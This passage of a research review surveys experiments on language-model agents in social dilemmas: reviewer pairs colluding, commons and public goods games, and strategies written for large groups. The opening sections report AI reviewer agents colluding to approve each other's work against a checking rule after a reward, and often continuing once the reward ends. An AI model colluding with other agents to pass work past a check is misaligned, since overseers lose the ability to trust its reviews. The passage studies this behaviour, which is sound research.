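| Without reward: newcomer approves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With reward: collusion re-forms, one colluder kept | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| With reward: collusion forms again, both agents new | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer never joined in. But the remaining agent usually kept breaking the rule alone. The newcomer's refusals somewhat influenced GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents, which had approved 88% and 100% of the work, respectively, when their old partners stayed. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement made no difference.

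With the reward, newcomers first rejected, then learned to approve, as the original agents had. Collusion returned more often with one colluder present than with two new agents, except with DeepSeek, where it always returned.

The pair re-forms faster mainly because only one agent still has to learn, and this head start does not require the colluder to persuade the newcomer. After a replacement, GPT-6-Luna colluders approved 75% of the time and newcomers 40%. If their decisions were independent, both would approve in 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. By the same calculation, two new agents, each approving 31% of the time, would both approve in about 10%, close to the actual 12%. Gemini newcomers were the only ones that clearly approved more often beside a colluder than beside another new agent, at 49% against 22%.

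Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer came from a different model. When both agents were new and came from the same pair of models, it formed in 38 of 90 runs. How quickly collusion re-formed depended largely on how readily new agents from the newcomer's model approved work.

Cahyono analysed only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is among slower pairs. In a small test with database questions instead of coding tasks, the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent still approved half the time without the reward, while the newcomer never did.

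### Wiping memory and removing the cause

Collusion often continued after the reward ended, even when neither agent was replaced. When Cahyono told both agents that the reward had ended, they still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini. Collusion stopped in every case when Cahyono wiped both agents' memories at the same time as ending the reward.

Removing part of the memory had mixed effects. Without the record of past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding and Gemini pairs colluded in 45% of episodes, but DeepSeek pairs colluded as before. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only the last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, while pairs with the full history still colluded in 72% of episodes. The persistence of collusion in the main experiment may therefore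 depend on agents keeping a complete transcript, which not every deployed agent does.

Removing the underlying cause of the collusion ended nearly all of it immediately. Cahyono let the agents send complete records, told them about the change and planted faulty work. Agents that had been colluding approved the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and two of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never approved it. The colluders were still able and willing to check work once they could follow the rule.

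### A habit fitted to a partner or a belief in memory

A frozen Q-learner stores a preferred price for each exact combination of its own and its rival's last prices. These preferences are fitted to one partner and lose most of their value when the partner changes. Cahyono suggests that the language-model colluder has instead learned that a summary is good enough evidence. This belief does not refer to a particular partner, so the agent can apply it to any partner.

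The wiping experiments support the claim that the behaviour depends on memory, but they do not establish that the memory works as a belief, since an agent might instead be following its own past example. Cahyono checked for simple repetition by giving agents that had mostly rejected work a new rule that allowed approval based on summaries. Nearly all immediately approved, so they were not just repeating their last decisions.

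Eschenbaum and colleagues' restricted sellers were also Q-learners, yet they kept prices high against a new rival, so the contrast is not simply between Q-learners and language models. Like Cahyono's colluders, these sellers behaved in a way that depended little on who the partner was. The form of a language model's memory may also matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round could keep prices high. Sellers that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often moved towards competition. The two designs differed in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory.

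The two kinds of learner are also only loosely comparable because their tasks differ. A seller has to coordinate on one of 15 prices, while a reviewer only approves or rejects. A fair test would have each kind of learner play the same game and then replace a partner.

### When cooperation has a cost

Cahyono's colluders had little reason to stop, because approving work carried no penalty. Each agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict, whatever the other agent decided, so when the partner's work was sound, approving it earned 10 points and rejecting it earned none. The situation is therefore not a social dilemma. After the reward stopped, approving work no longer earned points but still carried no penalty.

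Cahyono added a penalty of 10 points for each approval that broke the rule. Without an explanation of the penalty, collusion remained common, at 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes. But the penalty only cancelled the reward for approving sound work, without making approval worse than rejection.

A seller loses profit if it keeps its price high while a newcomer undercuts it. In the two-price example, it earns 0.12 per round when it could earn 0.22 by matching the newcomer's price. A language-model agent would see these losses in its history, so memory, which sustained approval in Cahyono's task, might end cooperation here. Longer histories usually lowered cooperation in *The Memory Curse*, which gives some reason to expect this.

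Cahyono tried to test replacement directly in five markets, each with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, but only three markets reached the collusive price range. In those three, both sellers priced within that range in all 30 observed rounds when neither was replaced, in nine of 30 after one replacement, and in one of 30 after two replacements. The newcomers opened with prices above the monopoly level, so collusion ended without a return to competition. The pilot therefore cannot show whether a language-model agent would keep cooperating with a newcomer that undercuts it.

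## Language-model groups sharing a resource or a common fund

Members of a group that shares a lake or a common fund cannot keep a greedy newcomer from benefiting from their restraint, whereas a seller can stop cooperating with a rival that undercuts it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language models can manage a shared resource, and added a greedy newcomer to some of the groups.

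### The fishing game, month by month

Five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. Everyone learns what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. From a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. Over the game's 12 months, this gives each agent 120 tons. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20.

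An agent that takes one extra ton from a full lake keeps all of it. The lake then holds 98 tons the next month, and the group must catch two tons less than usual to refill it. If all five agents share this loss equally, the greedy agent loses only 0.4 tons.

Piatti and colleagues measured how many months the resource lasted and what share of runs survived all 12. They also told the same mathematical game as two other stories, one about shepherds on a common pasture and one about factories polluting a river. These were the best survival rates in 2024, with five runs per model and game:

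| Model | Fishing | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Every other model failed in every run, usually by using up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked.

Many of these failures may have come from poor arithmetic rather than greed. In another version, the researchers told the agents how much each could take before the resource started to shrink. GPT-4o then survived every run of all three games, and the average survival time across models rose by four months.

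### A greedy newcomer

In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined. The newcomer's prompt described it as an agent that just wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish were left and was willing to break the rules. The prompt for the other four described them as caring about their village and its people.

| Game | Survival rate without newcomer | With newcomer | Average months without newcomer | With newcomer |
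|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Pollution | 40% | 0% | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| All three | 53% | 33% | 9.3 | 6.6 |

The overall drop from 53% to 33% amounts to three runs out of 15, and none of them were fishing runs. The newcomer can't have caused all the failures. The pollution groups lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one of them must have collapsed before the newcomer arrived in month four.

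Adding a newcomer to the fishing game made the catches less equal but did not clearly reduce the total catch. Piatti and colleagues report a drop from 109 to 81 tons per agent, but the 109 figure matches GPT-4-turbo's result, and GPT-4o groups without a newcomer caught only 71 tons per agent.

The fishing groups probably survived because the newcomer was open to persuasion. In one published run, it took a large catch in month four and then cut back after talking with the others. A committed defector that took 51 tons every month would empty the lake in the sixth month, even if the others caught nothing. In *Social Priors*, every group failed when an agent trained to be antisocial replaced one of its five members.

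The test does not isolate the effect of the newcomer's greed, because the newcomer was also a stranger to the group and its arrival lowered each member's sustainable catch from 12.5 tons to 10.

### Later models and mixed groups

The 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game with three runs per model. The retested models passed or failed as before, but DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, survived every run and caught 99.5% of the possible total. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) also builds on GovSim.

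Curvo and colleagues also mixed models that fished sustainably with GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in the first month when it played with copies of itself:

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
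| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

The overfishing agents usually agreed to catch less once the others had explained the problem, but the first chat came only after the first catch. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The group can then refill the lake by catching six tons each the next month. With three or four overfishing agents, the lake collapsed before the first chat in five of the six runs. The last row shows that a single overfishing agent can make some groups fail, even groups that do well without one.

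Agents in GovSim learn only in context, from the record of earlier months and conversations. An agent's first catch therefore reflects its training and prompt, while GPT-4o-mini learned its later restraint during the game.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplication factor of 1.6. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups. Members of one group could pay one token to give another member one token or to take three away from them. The other group had no rewards or punishments. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's fund.

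| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
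| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The two o1 models often free-rode, but o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly kept contributing about half of its tokens. Comparing the three o3-mini settings comes closest to testing the effect of reasoning itself, since they use the same model. Average contributions rose with effort, although the single high-effort run also had more free-riding. The results don't establish that reasoning causes free-riding, because the o1 models also differ from the ordinary models in other parts of their training.

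Changing the incentives had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed about 18.7 tokens with a factor of 1.2 and 18.8 with a factor of 2.5. o1-mini's contributions fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4 when the factor rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though each contributed token then returned more to the contributor. Each variation was run only once, but the results suggest that both models' tendencies came from training. Experience within the game then reinforced these tendencies, as contributions in o1-mini's groups declined towards zero over the rounds. Each group contained copies of only one model, so the experiment does not show whether one free-riding reasoning model would reduce contributions in a cooperative group.

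### Adding steady cooperators

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two committed cooperators into groups of ten. These were bots that contributed everything they had in every round. The remaining agents all used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Contributions were tripled and split equally among the group, so each token returned 0.3 to its giver. In some groups the agents saw what each member contributed, and in others they saw only the average.

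Without bots, contributions fell by about three percentage points per round. With one bot they almost stopped falling, and with two they rose by about one percentage point per round. Showing individual contributions slowed the decline about as much as adding one bot did.

These effects can occur without the agents becoming more generous. Suppose each agent contributes four percentage points less than the others' average in the previous round. Without bots, contributions fall by four points every round. With one bot they settle at 64%, and with two at 82%, because the bots raise the average that the agents follow. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that agents in groups with two bots contributed less, relative to what they expected from others, than agents in groups without bots.

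After ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no bots, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Overall, having played with bots made no significant difference. The model mattered most. Gemini stayed generous, DeepSeek contributed about four of its ten tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The agents had thus adjusted to the bots during the earlier game, but their dispositions reappeared in the new setting.

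GPT-4.1 was an exception in one condition. After playing with two bots and visible individual contributions, it contributed more to the strangers as well. The effect outlasted the game in the condition where Hu and colleagues thought GPT-4.1 was cooperating for show, which fits poorly with their argument that it stops once nobody is watching. With only three groups per condition, the exception is weak evidence either way.

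The final round is also a severe test of whether cooperation lasts, because even a reliable conditional cooperator has reason to give less in a game played only once. Removing the bots from a group that keeps playing would test this more directly.

### Contributing whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how far newer models adjust to incentives and partners. In their game, six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

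A player's fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes it, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 · (1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing when *p* is above one half and by not contributing when *p* is below. When *p* is zero, there is no danger, so contributing only reduces what a player keeps.

The researchers varied the risk from 0 to 1, the wording, the stated goal and the partners. By a failure to adapt, they mean that an agent's contributions barely change when the most profitable choice does. Groups of copies contributed these amounts per player:

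| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, cash goal | 10% risk, cash goal | 90% risk, cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

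With the standard prompt, all the models except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk. Claude, Gemini and Qwen mostly stopped contributing when instructed that only their own cash payoff mattered. The standard prompt gave no goal, so uncertainty about the goal may explain part of the apparent failure. But even with the cash goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. The contributions at zero risk are stronger evidence than those at 10% risk, because a very cautious player might also contribute at 10%.

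The models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues placed one agent among five programmed players that always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. The paper's title is therefore too strong if it is read to mean that the agents ignored one another.

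A player whose five partners are committed defectors, never contributing, cannot reach the target alone. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna each contributed about 8 units before giving up, and Gemini contributed about 14. An agent that contributes 2 units per round can tell after the sixth round that the target is out of reach, so its first 12 units may only show that it was still trying to reach the target. Qwen and Grok each contributed about 30 units, more than a third of them after success had become impossible.

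### One different member

Huynh and colleagues also put different models in the same group from the start. Every all-Gemini group reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when one of the agents was Qwen. Gemini agents contribute exactly 20 units each, while Qwen usually skips the last round and stops at 18, which leaves the pool at 118, two units short of the target. At 90% risk, this shortfall reduces each Gemini agent's expected payoff from 20 to 2.

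Groups of Claude or Grok agents could usually take in a Qwen agent without failing because they contributed more than necessary. Five Claude agents at 20.9 units each and one Qwen agent at 18 would bring the pool to about 122. The most efficient cooperators were therefore the most vulnerable to a small change in membership.

The researchers then used the measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents switch to the models used by higher earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, this process favoured Qwen, because an agent that pays less than the others in its group always earns more than they do. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, it favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Qwen agents often ended up together in groups that missed the target, which lowered their average payoff. The simulated agents learn by switching models, and the models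 themselves do not change.

### Dispositions from training and from prompts

A prompt can also assign an agent a disposition. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) instructed some agents to defect until someone punished them and to cooperate from then on. Agents could later switch to a higher earner's strategy, but a formula outside the language model set the probability of switching.

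Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared the effect of the prompt with that of the model. The agents in a group shared a fish stock, and their starting instructions were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. They could punish one another, learn how others had fared and vote on a common rule. A run ended when the fish ran out or when an agent starved from catching too little.

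When fish grew back quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2%. When fish grew back slowly, the model explained 6% and the mix had no significant effect overall, though groups of larger models tended to last longer when they started out altruistic. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents, which use a reasoning model, lasted longest when growth was fast, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't always undermine cooperation.

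These agents also learned within the game. DeepSeek-R1 groups kept revising their rules about how much to fish, while GPT-4o groups left theirs almost unchanged. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from one another lasted about 16 rounds, compared with an average of about 21.

### Do the models recognise the game?

Language models are trained on many texts about public goods games and the tragedy of the commons, so their choices in an experiment may repeat those texts and be a poor guide to how they would manage a real budget or computing cluster. o1-mini's explanations provide some evidence of this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classified 36% of its reasons for contributing or not as equilibrium reasoning, compared with about 4% for the cooperative models.

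A simple check is to disguise the game. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project instead, Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as before, while the share of very low contributions by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%. This was one run, but it suggests that the textbook presentation accounted for part of o1-mini's free-riding and none of Llama's cooperation. Huynh and colleagues removed the name of their game and the references to climate and disaster, and average contributions hardly changed for most models. However, they kept the rules and numbers of a well-known experiment with people, so a model could still have recognised the game.

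The models' ability to identify the better strategy also doesn't seem to determine how they play. When asked separately which strategy would pay more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. They also contributed when there was no risk, which they would not have done if they had been recalling the textbook solution.

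Gupta and colleagues tried to limit recall by not telling the agents how their actions affected their payoffs. They still found large differences between models, so those differences do not depend on a familiar payoff table. But the models may still have recognized the scenario, since a group fishing from a shared lake is a textbook example of a commons problem.

The results from GovSim's different stories are harder to explain by recognition. If GPT-4o had recognised that the fishing, pasture and pollution games share a structure, it should have done about equally well in all three, but it survived 100%, 20% and 40% of runs respectively. Curvo and colleagues added a fourth story, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before their home becomes unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models, which had exhausted the lake within two months, lasted all 12 months in this version. In some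 runs the agents discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but they never did so when fishing. The story an agent is told can matter as much as the incentives, so a group that shares fish well may not share computing time as well.

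## Strategies written by language models in groups of 4 to 256

Experiments with language models usually involve small groups, partly because researchers have to query a model for every move. Willis and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 by asking the model only for a strategy, written as a computer program, and then running the program. They have in mind a service that many AI assistants share, each working for a different user, and that slows down for everyone when too many requests arrive. The assistants cannot identify or talk to one another, and they act too quickly for users to approve each decision, so users can only give them a general direction.

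### From an instruction to a program

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the larger study's prompt, the researchers explain the game and tell the model that its opponents are independent strategies from other AI systems, with no shared norms. They then ask for a strategy that fits one of eight adjectives. Altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial make up the Collective attitude, and individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish make up the Selfish attitude.

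The model first describes its strategy in words, then translates the description into Python. Separating the two steps keeps coding skill from influencing the choice of strategy and gives people a description to read before they deploy the program. The researchers replaced code that didn't run but kept code with strategic mistakes.

Three small models wrote the strategies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort to limit costs. Each wrote 512 programs per attitude and game, 9,216 in total across the three models. A program receives the group size as an input, so the same program can run in a group of 4 or 256.

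For the public goods game, the researchers published the program closest to the centre of each set. GPT's typical Collective program cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half of the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. Its typical Selfish program can also cooperate. It defects in the first two rounds and the last, but in between it cooperates if at least half of the others have cooperated for two rounds in a row and the number cooperating isn't falling. If fewer than half of them cooperate for two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game.

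The wording of the instruction also affected the strategies. In the shared-resource game, when the instruction used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies that were closer to the Selfish strategies than to the other Collective ones.

### The three games

Each game lasts 20 rounds. After every round, players see how many of the others cooperated, but not who.

- **Public goods.** The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally.
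- **Collective risk.** If at least half of the group cooperates in a round, every member gets 2. Defectors get 1 more in any case.
- **Shared resource.** A defector takes twice as much of the stock as a cooperator. If everyone cooperates, the stock grows back completely. A single round in which everyone defects empties it forever.

The researchers measure welfare efficiency, the group's total payoff rescaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% the highest. The same percentage can mean different things in different games. Universal defection scores 0% in the public goods game, but in the collective-risk game it scores 14% in a group of four and 24% in a group of 64. The worst outcome in the collective-risk game is to fall one cooperator short, because almost half of the group then contributes without any benefit. Universal cooperation scores only 71% and 75% in those two groups,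 since half as many cooperators would have been enough.

### Where welfare falls

Willis and colleagues filled groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with every possible mixture of one model's Collective and Selfish programs, drawing 200 random groups for each mixture.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Welfare collapses when the Collective share falls to about 40% | High welfare needs about 40% Collective | High at every size if all are Collective |
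| Gemini | Welfare stays good even if all are Selfish | High welfare needs about 50% Collective | Good for every mixture in groups of 4; about 50% in groups of 64 even if all are Collective |
| GPT | Same collapse as Claude, to nearly 0% with a Selfish majority | High welfare needs about 45% Collective | High at every size if all are Collective |

Gemini's result in the shared-resource game shows most clearly why testing only small groups is risky. Its strategies showed no problems in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but failed in larger groups. The cause of this failure is unclear.

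Testing each program individually would not have predicted these results either. Willis and colleagues also ran each program against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. Gemini's Collective programs for the public goods game cooperated in 39% of cases, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's, yet Gemini's groups held up best. Three-quarters of those cases concern the last round, and many would never occur in a real game. They attribute Gemini's success mainly to its Selfish programs, which were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round.

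GPT's two typical programs show how abruptly cooperation can collapse. Suppose 32 members of a group of 64 run the Collective program and 32 run the Selfish one. Half of the group cooperates in the first two rounds, which is enough for the Selfish members to join in from the third. Everyone then cooperates until the last round, and welfare efficiency is 92.5%. With 31 Collective members, the first round is one cooperator short of half, nobody cooperates again, and efficiency is 2.4%. The thresholds vary among the 1,024 different programs in GPT's full sets, so the real decline is less sudden.

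### When users copy one another

The mixtures above are fixed by the experimenters. To find out which mixtures might arise by themselves, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. Each generation has four steps:

1. Users' agents play in random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another, until each has played four games.
2. Each user compares payoffs with one random other user, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 50% if the payoffs are equal and 73% if the gap is as large as possible.
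3. The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance of being redrawn at random.
4. Anyone whose model or attitude has changed gets a random program from the matching set.

Users thus copy a setup and not a strategy, because most people would know which assistant a friend uses but not how it makes decisions. These are the averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs:

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Collective users | Most common setup |
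|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Shared resource | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Shared resource | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better a result than the 4% in the public goods game, because it is about what a group would score if everyone defected. The large groups therefore almost never averted the disaster.

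The contrast between the two group sizes held when the researchers made users four times more or four times less sensitive to payoff gaps. Efficiency stayed at or below 26% in groups of 64 and at or above 49% in groups of four.

### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helps in the public goods and shared-resource games. If 40% of users are Collective, a random group of four has about a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of being wholly Collective, while a group of 64 has almost no chance. If wholly Collective groups earn much more than others, the Collective attitude can spread even though it does worse than the Selfish one within mixed groups.

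But wholly Collective groups are probably not the main reason. Because groups form at random, a Selfish user meets three Collective partners just as often as a Collective user does, and may earn even more from them. GPT's typical programs give these total payoffs over 20 rounds of the public goods game:

| Collective partners out of 3 | Chance if 40% are Collective | Payoff if Collective | Payoff if Selfish |
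|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 43% | 37 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 29% | 38.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 6% | 40 | 41.5 |

In a group of four, a user earns more by being Collective only when exactly one partner is Collective, because the user's cooperation then brings cooperation up to half the group and leads the other two to cooperate. With three Collective partners, a user does slightly better by being Selfish. The case with one Collective partner is common enough that Collective users earn 6.5 more on average. In a group of 64, one user makes this difference only if exactly 31 of the other 63 are Collective, which has a probability of 3%, and the Selfish attitude earns about 0.5 more.

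The makeup of small groups also varies more. When 40% of the population are Collective users, they make up at least half the members in 52% of groups of four but only 7% of groups of 64. Most groups of four of these programs would therefore cooperate, while most groups of 64 drawn from the same population would not.

The sensitivity tests also suggest that lucky groupings did not play a large role. When each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, chance had less influence on its payoff, but the results hardly changed. In the shared-resource game, outcomes can be good with few Collective users. When users were more sensitive to payoff gaps, Gemini's Selfish setup spread to 87% of users in groups of four and only 12% were Collective, yet efficiency rose from 91% to 94%.

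### Size or incentive?

In the public goods game, the multiplication factor stays at 2, so the private return from contributing shrinks as the group grows. These results therefore do not establish that group size itself causes large groups to fail.

The other two games have the same problem. In the collective-risk game, a contribution changes the outcome only if it brings the group exactly to the threshold. If each of the others decides by coin toss, the chance of this is 38% in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64.

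In the shared-resource game, a lone defector in a small group damages its own future harvests. If all other members always cooperate, an agent that also cooperates gets 40 units over 20 rounds, according to the game's formulas. An agent that always defects gets about 46 units in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64. The incentive to defect is therefore far weaker in the small group, which may explain much of the difference between 91% and 15%.

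*Coopshift* (2026) points out that experiments with people have varied group size and private return separately. That would be easy to do here, because the programs also receive the multiplication factor as an input. In a group of 64, a factor of 32 would restore the private return. Gemini's typical Collective program keeps cooperating if at least *n*/*k* others cooperated, so it would need only two other cooperators instead of 32. GPT's would still need half of the group, so restoring the private return would probably help some models much more than others.

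Other experiments have changed the number of language-model agents without changing the incentive in this way. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found no systematic trend in how often agents lied in groups of 3 to 10, in games where adding players does not change the kinds of opportunity that lying offers. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that size can matter by itself. In their game, two agents score points by choosing the same word, and population size does not affect the points. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, describe Flint et al. as finding that, above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. But these agents have no reason to defect, so the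 result is only weak evidence about social dilemmas.

A larger population can have a different effect from larger groups. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations of different sizes but always used groups of six. When the population was a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. As a result, 47% of groups reached the target at 90% risk, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. At moderate and high risk, a population of just seven or eight was enough for imitation to favour the model that contributed exactly its fair share.

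### The same model in pairs

Willis and colleagues' agents are anonymous, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, so they cannot respond specifically to whoever defected. Evidence from pairs of agents suggests that anonymity matters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the 2025 study with newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, whose Selfish programs did well in groups of 64.

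In each population of 12, every agent played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every other agent. Agents had an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. After each tournament, a copy of one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff, replaced a random agent, until all had the same attitude. These are the results for GPT-5.4 Mini with the standard prompt:

| Starting population | Random mistakes | Runs that ended all aggressive |
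|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | None | 2% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% of moves | 14% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | None | 22% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% of moves | 52% |

If attitude did not affect payoffs, a population that started with eight aggressive agents would end all aggressive in 67% of runs. Selection therefore worked against aggression in every row, though mistakes weakened this selection. When two cooperative agents meet, they can keep cooperating with each other however many aggressive agents there are, which is impossible in a public goods game that includes everyone.

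Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection method or the population size explains the contrast with the larger study. The switch from pairs to groups could also explain it, and could matter more than either.

### Generations of agents in a donor game

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copy only a setup. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied what happens when agents pass on the strategies themselves. Twelve copies of one model each write a one-sentence strategy, then play a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, the agents form pairs. The donor gives up any share of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The pairings rule out direct repayment, but generous agents can earn a reputation because a donor learns what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up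 to three steps.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own versions and take the empty places. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations and repeated the run five times with each of three models.

Average resources rose in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o societies became less generous in all five runs. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash societies improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. In one set of sample strategies, a first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40% and a tenth-generation agent by giving 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

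Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles that of other learners whose starting points determine whether they end in cooperation or defection.

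Cooperation depended on what agents knew about others. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. In another version, donors could punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer, while Claude agents ended up richer even though they punished in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

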